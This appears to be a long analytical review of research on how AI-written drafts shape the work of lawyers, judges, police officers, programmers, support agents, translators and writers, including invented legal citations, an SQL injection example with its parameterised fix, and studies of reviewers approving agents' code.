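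*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these cases involve people who represented themselves. Those cases aren't failures of professional review, but many others involve lawyers. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case after finding fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In London, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

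A lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching for it, which takes a minute or two. When an invented case reaches a judge, probably nobody searched for it. Such filings show that a professional's signature on a document doesn't guarantee that anyone did even the easiest check.

The cases in Charlotin's database can't show how often review fails, because a miss rate must also count the faulty drafts that lawyers corrected, and those don't appear in court records. The database is also missing some of the faulty drafts that got through, because an opponent or a judge has to notice the error and a court has to write about it. It also includes some cases in which somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

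The number of filings lawyers draft with AI is also unknown. The 1,492 cases would be about 0.15% of a hypothetical one million AI-assisted filings in American courts, or 0.015% of a hypothetical ten million. A rising count could mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges are checking more often.

The count also misses nearly all subtler errors. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas argues that an invented precedent is the easy error to catch, and that a lawyer can verify every citation and still miss a stretched holding, an omitted authority or an argument in the wrong legal terms. The false ultrasound in Mr Ellis's case is like the invented precedent, and the strained calf is like the argument in the wrong terms. Opponents have every reason to attack a bad argument, but they'll seldom know it began in an AI draft.

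### Orders that courts took back

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) reports that judges now openly acknowledge drafting opinions with AI. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the state law at issue.

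Both judges later wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley to explain what had happened. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before his office completed its normal review. If so, the two orders are evidence about how offices handle drafts, but not much evidence about whether an AI draft sways a judge who reads it attentively.

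An Indian case is more troubling because a second court could have caught the error. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes an insolvency ruling that relied on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The three came from the tribunal's own research, and the bank's lawyers had never cited them. They survived the first appeal before the Supreme Court set the appeal decision aside in July 2026. In another Indian case, a High Court noticed that AI had invented four authorities but let the decision stand because it found the reasoning sound. The Supreme Court disagreed with that approach and treated the citations as a matter of the integrity of the judicial process.

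The High Court's position has some merit, since a judge can reach the right result and then add bad citations. But the reasoning may have come from the same draft as the citations, and a court that reads it and finds it convincing is in much the same position as the doctor who finds "strained calf" convincing.

### What the camera heard

Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges often rely on a police officer's report long before anyone testifies. In 2024 the body-camera maker Axon introduced Draft One, a program that writes the narrative part of these reports. It transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for details the officer has to supply. The officer fills in or removes the gaps, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate before submitting it.

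Like a doctor using an AI scribe, a police officer was present at the events the draft describes. But a police report has to record what the officer saw and why he acted, and much of that isn't in the audio. If he stopped a driver because of a movement towards the glove compartment, he has to add that himself, and a draft built around what people said may lead him to leave it out. The draft may also give a smoother sequence of events than he remembers, and after reading it he may find it hard to separate that version from his own memory. He also has a personal stake in the report, since it may be the main justification for his use of force.

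These are reasons to expect an effect on content, but few studies have measured one. In Axon's own blind comparison, raters judged Draft One reports to be as good as or better than officers' unaided reports on qualities such as completeness and neutrality. A report can be complete and neutral and still be wrong about what happened. The best-known independent trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024) by Adams and colleagues, randomly assigned officers in a New Hampshire department to write with or without the program. It measured time and found no significant saving.

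General-purpose chatbots can be worse because they give an officer more control over the framing. Bot Mutiny relays a *Guardian* report about an English officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. He asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal upheld the attacker's four-year sentence but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking the statement for factual errors would not have caught its slant, which the officer had requested.

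Researchers could test whether ordinary report drafts change what officers record by having some officers dictate a short account before seeing the draft, then comparing their final reports with those of officers who saw the draft first. They could partly check both sets of reports against video of the incident. California now requires departments to keep the AI's first draft, so researchers should at least be able to count what officers there add, remove and leave unchanged.

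## Do programmers take over the approach in suggested code?

Software teams already keep the kind of record that California now requires of police departments. They store every version of their code, with the name of whoever changed it and often the reviewers' comments. Unlike doctors and lawyers, they can also check a draft by running it. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, rejects anything that breaks the rules of the language, and automated tests compare the program's output with the right answer. These checks catch many mistakes within seconds, but a program that passes them all can still use a poor approach.

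### From one line to a whole change

What a programmer reviews depends on how the suggestion reaches her. With *inline completion*, grey text appears ahead of the cursor as she types, and she can accept it with one key. She usually has a plan and checks a few lines against it, but sometimes the suggestion appears before she has one. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, turned completion off for their experiment because in trial sessions it often supplied a whole solution before participants had started thinking of their own.

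In a chat with a model, a programmer describes the problem in words and gets back a block of code with an explanation. She has to decide what she wants, but she can leave the method to the model.

A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, and submits its edits as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the project. With GitHub's Copilot, a maintainer only has to assign the task, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The reviewer then sees a list of added and deleted lines, perhaps across a dozen files. The agent has already chosen the approach, and the list doesn't include the options it passed over.

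Often nobody has discussed the approach before the code is written. In the real working sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases, and Claude Code and similar agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 engineers and observation of their work, describes a shift from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it during review. This is harder during review because a reviewer can read a finished database query without noticing that there were other ways to build it, a choice the writer would have had to make.

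### A query that passes its test

Suppose a programmer at Mr Ellis's clinic is adding a search box so that staff can find patients by surname. She types the first line, and the assistant completes the other two:

```python
def find_patient(s):
    query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + s + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function joins strings of text to build a command in SQL, the language most databases use. Her test checks that a search for "Ellis" returns one record, and it passes. She thinks `s` is a poor name for a variable, changes it to `surname` and accepts the rest.

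Then somebody types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The first quotation mark closes the surname early, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient. Programmers call this *SQL injection*: the user's input has become part of the command. The remedy is a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats whatever the user types as a name:

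```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

A missing bracket would have stopped the program from running, and a misspelt column name would have made the test fail. A search for "O'Brien" would also have failed, because the apostrophe ends the surname early and makes the command invalid. The programmer could fix that search by doubling every apostrophe in the input, but she would still build the next query in the same way.

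A security scanner would probably flag the joined strings, and an AI reviewer might too. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of 265 known flaws. But neither tool is likely to have information about what the clinic's receptionists are allowed to see. Even the parameterised query fetches every column, perhaps including diagnoses, without checking whether the person searching is allowed to see them. To find that fault, the programmer has to ask who will use the search and what they need, and nothing in the three lines prompts her to do so.

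In BaxBench, a benchmark for the server side of web applications, attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written programs that worked correctly, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that insecure code already in a project can lead agents to write more of it, although the agents often identified the flaw when asked to review their own work.

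### Fourteen developers thinking aloud

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) looked for lapses of judgment in ordinary programming. They watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each, thinking aloud and using whichever AI tools they liked. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as removing the padding around a text field. Of these actions, 808 involved AI.

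To decide whether an action was biased, the researchers compared what the developer did and said with 15 categories of bias, which they had narrowed down from a list of 239 biases with a psychologist's help. *Suggester preference*, for example, means favouring a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. *Fixation* means sticking to an initial assumption after the evidence or the task has changed. One developer, who disliked HTML, asked ChatGPT for a dashboard written entirely in Python and pasted in the answer without reading it. When the code failed, he did the same with another chatbot until a version ran without errors seven minutes later. The researchers classified this as suggester preference.

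They coded 56.4% of the AI-related actions as biased, against 48.8% of all actions. The second figure includes the first group, so a fairer comparison is with the 1,205 actions that didn't involve AI, where the share was 43.7%. (The paper's abstract describes AI interactions as 56.4% of the biased actions, but its own counts, 456 out of 983, give 46.4%.)

The researchers judged how developers reached their decisions, not whether the resulting code was right, so these percentages are not error rates. One developer counted as biased for thanking ChatGPT, and another for choosing a charting library because he already had it in mind, though it may have been a good library. Some of the categories, such as treating a tool as human, hardly apply to work without AI, which could have inflated the gap. The effect was probably small, because an older set of categories, designed before AI assistants,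 gave 53.7% for AI-related actions and 42.7% for the rest. A bigger worry is that 14 people produced all 2,013 actions, so a few careless developers could account for much of the difference.

The closest thing to a measure of harm was whether developers later reversed an action by undoing, redoing or discarding it. Fixation had the highest reversal rate, at 43.4% (33 of 76 AI-related actions). A preference for quick results led to more reversals, 46, but out of 156 actions. Across all categories, developers reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and about 29.0% of the others, so the bias label hardly predicted wasted work.

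Programmers also have to notice that a suggested approach is wrong before they can decide to abandon it. One developer accepted Copilot's version of a function as correct, hit an error, realised that the approach was wrong and wrote the function herself. The programmer at the clinic gets no error, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. Even so, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers easily accept AI output at first but eventually keep only 52% of the suggestions.

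### Forty solutions with AI and forty without

Saghi and colleagues had 20 students each solve four Python problems, two with Copilot's chat and two without. In each pair, one problem required an algorithm that met a time or memory limit, and the other required designing a small application. Raters judged 32 of the 40 solutions produced with Copilot to be correct, compared with 18 of the 40 produced without it.

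The researchers then used a model that turns code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs lie close together, and measured the distances between sound solutions to the same problem. On the algorithmic problems, solutions written with AI were on average 44.9% closer to one another. On the design problems, the difference was not significant.

The students seem to have converged on the model's usual algorithms, and this may have been good for them. If a problem has one efficient solution, people who find it will write similar code. The result rests on only two problems, since the other two algorithmic problems didn't allow a comparison. Of the 16 students who let the AI write the code, 11 still went through it by hand to judge its quality and check whether it followed their own plan.

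Designs may also become more alike when people have AI do the whole job. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 people with 73 different design problems used the same AI tool and ended up with about a dozen distinct designs, despite instructions to avoid a generic AI look. They accepted a quarter of the tool's output without comment. Everyone in the study used the tool, so it's unclear how varied their designs would have been without it.

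### Is code written with AI less secure?

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on this, from 2023, in which Perry and colleagues gave five security-related tasks to 47 people with a wide range of experience. Participants who had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote more secure code.

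Other experiments have not confirmed a general effect, though they used different tasks and tools, so they weren't strict replications. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write C and found little difference in security bugs between those with and without AI help. In a study of 25 people by Asare and colleagues, those with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task and did about equally well on the easier one.

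An experiment by Oh and colleagues, in the same review, most closely addresses the clinic's question. Some of the 30 professional developers were given an assistant deliberately corrupted to suggest insecure code, and those who used it were more likely to write insecure code. Evidently, professionals will adopt a bad approach if the tool suggests one. The harm an ordinary assistant does then depends on how often it suggests a bad approach and how often developers would have chosen that approach anyway.

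In the largest of these experiments, Jost and colleagues hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to write code for registering users, logging them in and managing a list of links, and asked all of them to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. On a scale from 0 to 5, the working programs scored 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but none of the differences was significant.

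SQL injection, the clinic's mistake, was most common among developers working without AI. The researchers found it in 21% of their working programs, compared with 7% for those using free Gemini and 14% for those using the paid version. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with it. But at least 93% of the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four developers reported guarding against it. Gemini seems to have supplied the well-known safeguards, but almost nobody in any group added protection against cross-site request forgery, which few developers think of.

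This comparison may make the free version look better than it is, because the researchers scored only working programs, and only 41 of its 53 users produced one, compared with 47 of the 53 people without AI. The researchers also didn't see what Gemini suggested, so they couldn't count the bad suggestions that developers caught. One developer reported that Gemini's first login code would have stored passwords as plain text. Gemini gave another developer a query with a question mark, as in the parameterised version above. He replaced it with the syntax he thought was right, then found that Gemini had been correct.

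Evidence from real projects is also mixed. In *SWE-chat*, code written almost entirely by agents triggered a security scanner about 3.8 times as often as code that people wrote alone. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests and found no class of security weakness that was more common in the agents' work. People choose which jobs to give an agent, so either result could reflect the kind of job more than who wrote the code.

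### Where reviewers look

Few experiments have scored how well programmers review AI code with known faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rarely fixed a silent defect that came after a success. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study reviewers as they read pull requests with planted faults, some in code labelled as AI-written. The reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently. The researchers told them in advance that nobody would count the faults they found, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped.

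An older experiment did count faults, but the AI had drafted the review instead of the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes starting from a list of comments by GPT-4. When they had the list, the developers kept 89% of its comments and mostly stayed near the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They found a larger number of minor problems with the list than without it, but not a larger number of serious ones. In both cases, the median reviewer found half of the planted problems.

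Most of GPT-4's comments were valid, so the developers had good reason to keep them. If the comments did any harm, it was by making the developers search the rest of the program less thoroughly. An agent's summary of its own pull request might narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, although this experiment didn't test that.

### Approved without comment

Much of the field evidence comes from *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them from the better-known projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and visible human participation in only 15.9%. Most of the others were reviewed only by AI agents.

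A maintainer can review a change and merge it without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't show that nobody reviewed it. OpenAI's Codex also lowers the overall rate of recorded reviews, since it produced about two thirds of these pull requests and *Not All Agents Are Equal* found review records for only 5.4% of its changes, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. In projects with both agent and human authors, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones.

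The content of the comments did differ. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% of those on human changes. The researchers counted nearly everything else as human review, even "thanks". A comment asking the clinic's assistant to rename `s` would count as human involvement even if its author hadn't thought about the query.

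*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged code changes by AI agents and found that 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. This result doesn't show whether the reviewers agreed with the approach or never considered it.

It is also unclear whether review is getting stricter or laxer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly 14%, the level for human changes, by early 2026. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines, while approval of human changes in the same projects fell. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*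 (2026) found that the rise persisted after allowing for the date and the size of the change, although only 65% of reviewers showed it.

Both trends can be true if more changes get a reviewer and each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy, though Agarwal and colleagues see them as opposites. Approval may also rise without reviewers becoming careless, because they may learn which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its difficulty. The comparison between agents' changes and human ones also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as independent, agents' changes get more independent review than human ones. Otherwise, they get less.

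Other figures suggest reviewers resist AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, teams merged 41% of the agents' attempts to speed up a program and 80% of the human ones. Part of that gap arose because human authors often merged their own changes without approval, but reviewers also approved a smaller share of the agents' changes, 35% against 53%. In one project, the same code deletion went through when a person submitted it but stalled when a bot did. The reviewers there seem to have responded more to who wrote the code than to what it did.

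## Do suggested replies make support agents and other writers more alike?

Support agents get suggested replies while a customer is waiting, whereas a programmer can leave a pull request until the next day. An agent may see hundreds of these suggestions in a week, and her colleagues see suggestions from the same model. This makes a support centre a good place to study whether AI drafts make people's work more alike.

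In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers owned small businesses in the United States. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents.

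The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were available to train agents to use it. Members of the same team therefore got it at different times, and the researchers could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who were still waiting. This is weaker than a randomized trial, since managers chose the order and the agents they chose first were already somewhat better than the rest. Comparing agents with their own earlier records accounts for lasting differences between them, but would not help if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway.

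With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not change significantly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

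### From 0.55 to 0.61

Weak agents could catch up with strong ones without sounding like them, so the researchers also compared what the two groups wrote. Like Saghi and colleagues with students' code, they had a model turn each agent's text into a list of numbers, and they calculated the *cosine similarity* of the lists. For two lists **a** and **b**, this is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

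The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1, and unrelated texts close to 0.

Without the assistant, the similarity between the writing of the most and least skilled agents was steady at 0.55. Among agents who had it, the figure rose to 0.61. Before the assistant arrived, an agent's own writing from one month to the next scored only 0.67, because her customers and their problems changed. The rise was therefore about half the gap between the two groups' original similarity and an agent's similarity to her own earlier writing.

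The less skilled agents' writing changed more, so they probably moved towards the top agents rather than the reverse. The developers intended this when they gave the top agents' chats extra weight. The Boston oncologists also agreed more when they had drafts, but they were converging on a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically on the best oncologists' work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their analysis of the text only suggestive, because agents also write differently when customers ask about different things.

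Some of the change was in the agents' English. After agents got the assistant, a language model rated their messages as easier to understand and more like those of native speakers of American English, and agents in the Philippines improved most. Customers probably benefited from the clearer messages. The second rating is more debatable because it measures how closely messages match one national style. Filipino agents often wish customers a blessed day, which is correct English but unusual in American customer service, so an agent who drops the phrase may score higher on that rating without becoming clearer.

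### When the suggestions stopped

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed them most closely in their first month gained nearly 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. Following suggestions may have caused the difference, or agents may have followed them more when they had more to gain.

Agents, including the sceptical ones, followed more of the suggestions over time. The best agents increased their use as quickly as the others, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top agents are tempted to accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better answer themselves. This could eventually make the assistant worse too, because the company keeps training it on top agents' chats. The researchers saw no sign during the study that the assistant had got worse.

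A weak agent who writes like a strong one may have learned good practice, or may only be passing on the assistant's words. Technical failures made it possible to test this, because they cut off suggestions for some agents for a few minutes to a few hours. For example, on 10 September 2020 an engineer crashed the system with a load test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30 to 40% to almost 100%. During an outage, agents who had only been passing on suggestions should have returned to their old speed.

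During outages, agents finished chats about 15 to 25% faster than before they had the assistant. The gain was small if the outage came a month after they started using it and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning kept their speed during outages, while those who had often ignored them were no faster than before they had it.

This is good evidence that the agents retained something, but the estimates are noisy. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10 to 15% shorter than before, so taken literally, the estimates imply that agents were faster without suggestions than with them. More likely, the outages coincided with easier problems, or there were too few outages for a precise estimate. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

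Even a precise result would have two possible explanations. The company's best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, and novices may have learned something about diagnosis by picking up this habit from the suggestions. They may also have memorized stock phrases, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which save time because they can type them from memory when the system is down. Agents who followed the suggestions closely would have had more practice at both.

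A better test would use problems on which the assistant had never made a suggestion. Agents should do better on these if they have learned to diagnose problems, but not if they have only memorised replies. The company's records may already contain suitable chats, because the assistant makes no suggestions on topics with too little training data. Another test is whether people repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested this with a fictitious task of diagnosing disease from images, and found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error without it. The participants were not clinicians, but the result shows that people can retain errors as well as good practices from working with an AI.

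### Four weeks at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of its professional support agents and withheld it from another 3,045. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, such as speeding up an exchange. Agents could send the draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

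Agents used the drafts in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Unedited use grew over the four weeks, while edited use stayed about the same. With the assistant, agents identified the problem 8% faster, and customers gave slightly better ratings. But about 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, the same share as without the assistant. Agents' authority to grant refunds or exchanges had not changed, so a better-worded reply often led to the same outcome.

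As in the American company, the gap between agents narrowed, but here the best agents clearly did worse. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised the lowest fifth's ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered the highest fifth's by 0.28. Customers of the highest fifth also came back slightly more often.

The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size, which is surprisingly large. The lowest fifth of agents used the drafts in about 39% of chats, and only in the opening stage, so a rise of 0.81 implies that using them in every chat would add more than two points out of five. Regression to the mean would also narrow the gap, but comparing agents with control agents from the same fifth should remove its effect, and the researchers say that random assignment allows this comparison.

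The best agents used the assistant least, in about 18% of chats, so copying bad drafts does not seem to be what hurt them. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and answered more slowly in the later stages. If they are right, a draft can make a good agent perform worse even when she doesn't adopt its content.

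Customers also wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just agreed, even after the stage in which the assistant helped. This saves them work, but a customer who answers "yes" to a ready-made diagnosis may leave out the detail that would have contradicted it. Mr Ellis might do the same if his doctor wrote back about his strained calf. The rate of repeat contacts did not change, which suggests that the shorter replies did no great harm on average.

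Ni and colleagues also describe a field study by Zhang and Narayandas, in which suggestions made support agents faster and customers' messages more positive. The agents' messages became more empathetic and informative. It isn't obvious that anyone should want the weaker agents at these companies to go back to their old replies.

### What machine translation leaves behind

Translators corrected machine drafts long before doctors or lawyers did. They call this *post-editing*, and researchers have spent years comparing the results with translations that people write from scratch.

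*Post-editese* (2019), by Toral, compared the two in three collections of texts covering five translation directions. The post-edited translations had a narrower range of words and a smaller share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. A common measure of range is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The leg is swollen and the leg is sore" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. (The ratio falls as texts get longer, so it is fair only for texts of similar length.)

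*Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) explains, in its summary of earlier work, that machine translation systems tend to use words that were common in their training data. Raw machine output therefore has the least varied vocabulary, human translation has the most, and post-edited text falls in between. Translators evidently restore some of the variety when they edit, but Toral argues that the machine's wording also primes them, so traces of the draft remain after they improve it. Two translators who correct the same draft would then share traces that they would not have had if each had started from the original.

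Professional translators seem to save time largely by leaving much of the draft unchanged. In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 of them translated into six very different languages. In the languages where post-editing saved the most time, they made fewer edits and accepted more sentences unchanged. The cataract surgeons who edited AI answers showed the same pattern. If drafts generally save time this way, an employer can't get the full time saving without the drafts influencing the final text.

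Less varied wording is not necessarily worse. Toral treats more varied wording as better in his analysis, but he acknowledges that consistency also matters, particularly in technical translation. A manual is worse if it calls the same part a "valve" on one page and a "tap" on the next. In a novel, however, the translator's choice between near-synonyms may be much of what readers value.

When a draft is poor, what it leaves in the final text includes errors. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several translation systems on specialised texts and found that translators' final versions tended to be worse when the machine's output was worse. Experts in language technology, however, produced good versions even from the weakest system's output. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 30 novices, none of them professionals,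 edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. The novices deleted and rewrote more when the draft was poor, but its wording could still influence their edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

### Opinions that move together

Drafts can affect what people think as well as the words they choose. The early evidence comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They recruited 1,506 Americans online, who were not professional writers, and asked them to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

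People given suggestions were about twice as likely as those without to argue the model's side in any given sentence, even though they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model. Their views also shifted. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even among people who probably disagreed with the model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

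Haste may explain part of the effect on the posts. Writers who took four to six minutes still moved towards the model's side, but those who finished in under 160 seconds moved almost twice as far. Writers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the question.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in experiments they published in 2026, also with members of the public. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Many of them presumably already had opinions on the topics, which included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

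A shift of this kind does not by itself make people more alike, because if everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they disagree as much as before. Opinions converge if people who start further from the model's view move further towards it. If everyone has the same weight on advice, *w*, the distance between any two people shrinks to 1 − *w* times what it was. With *w* = 0.2, two people at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale would end up 3.2 points apart instead of 4. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, which would work against convergence. Whether or not opinions converge, a slant that moves everyone in the same direction doesn't cancel out in a large group as individual quirks do.

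A model can make slanted suggestions without being instructed to. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. The participants were online workers, not professional writers. About half of them, chosen at random, received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers had told the model nothing about culture, but its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

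With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, in both what they chose to write about and how they described it. Some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions also made essays within each country more alike. About 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the AI, compared with 42% in the Americans'. The Indians altered suggestions in slightly more of their essays than the Americans did, so they were not editing carelessly, but they had more to correct and did not correct all of it.

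The loss of individuality is easier to see in these essays because they have no right answer. An essay about a writer's favourite festival is meant to give that writer's own account, so it fails if it reads like somebody else's. A support agent who adopts a standard explanation of a payroll error, by contrast, may be replacing a worse one. The leave request is more like workplace writing, and the model's suggestions for it were mostly stock phrases that an employee in either country might use.

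### 150 reports out of 160

A report on a product's fault has to get the facts right, like an answer to a payroll query, but readers also want the reporter's own judgment of how serious the fault is, as they would in an essay. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. The students were not professionals, and most had never done such work. Each worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested questions to try, flagged possible failures and drafted the report.

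The students submitted 150 of the tool's 160 draft reports unchanged. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 96% of these the student recorded the same type of failure. Yet by the researchers' count, only 51 of the 310 attempts provoked the intended failure. Some of the other flags may have concerned different failures, but several students complained of false alarms, and many of the reports probably described problems that did not exist or hardly mattered. The students rated 43% of exchanges as highly or critically serious when they used AI tools, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

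The students were in a classroom, short of time and with little at stake, so the figure of 150 out of 160 probably overstates how often professionals would do the same. It also covers only the last step. The suggested questions raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3.

Each student's work became more varied with the AI tools. The typical kind of attack was tried by about 21 students instead of 10, and rarely used kinds became more common. But the group covered no new kinds of attack, because the students had together already tried every kind without AI. Six students also said that the suggestions had constrained them, and one began to write questions in the AI's style.

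### When people ought to differ

Similarity is good when there is a known right answer and people differ only because some of them don't know it. A customer should hear the same refund rule from every agent, and a patient should get the same advice about washing after an eye operation, whoever gives it. In such cases, it makes sense to judge the drafts by whether they are right, not by how much variety they remove.

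Disagreement is useful when nobody is sure of the answer, especially when an organisation relies on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers working without a draft each miss a certain danger 30% of the time, independently of each other. Both miss it 9% of the time. Now suppose they read the same draft, which reduces each reviewer's misses to 20% but leads them to miss the same cases. Both now miss the danger 20% of the time. A study that scored reviewers one at a time would report a benefit, even though the pair lets through more than twice as many errors.

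Even without a shared draft, reviewers are never entirely independent, because they share training and read the same patient's message. Sharing one won't make them miss exactly the same errors. The experiments with support agents measured agents individually, so they can't show how much a shared draft makes reviewers miss the same errors at work. A trial could measure this by giving two reviewers the same draft, drafts from different models or no draft, and counting the errors that both miss.

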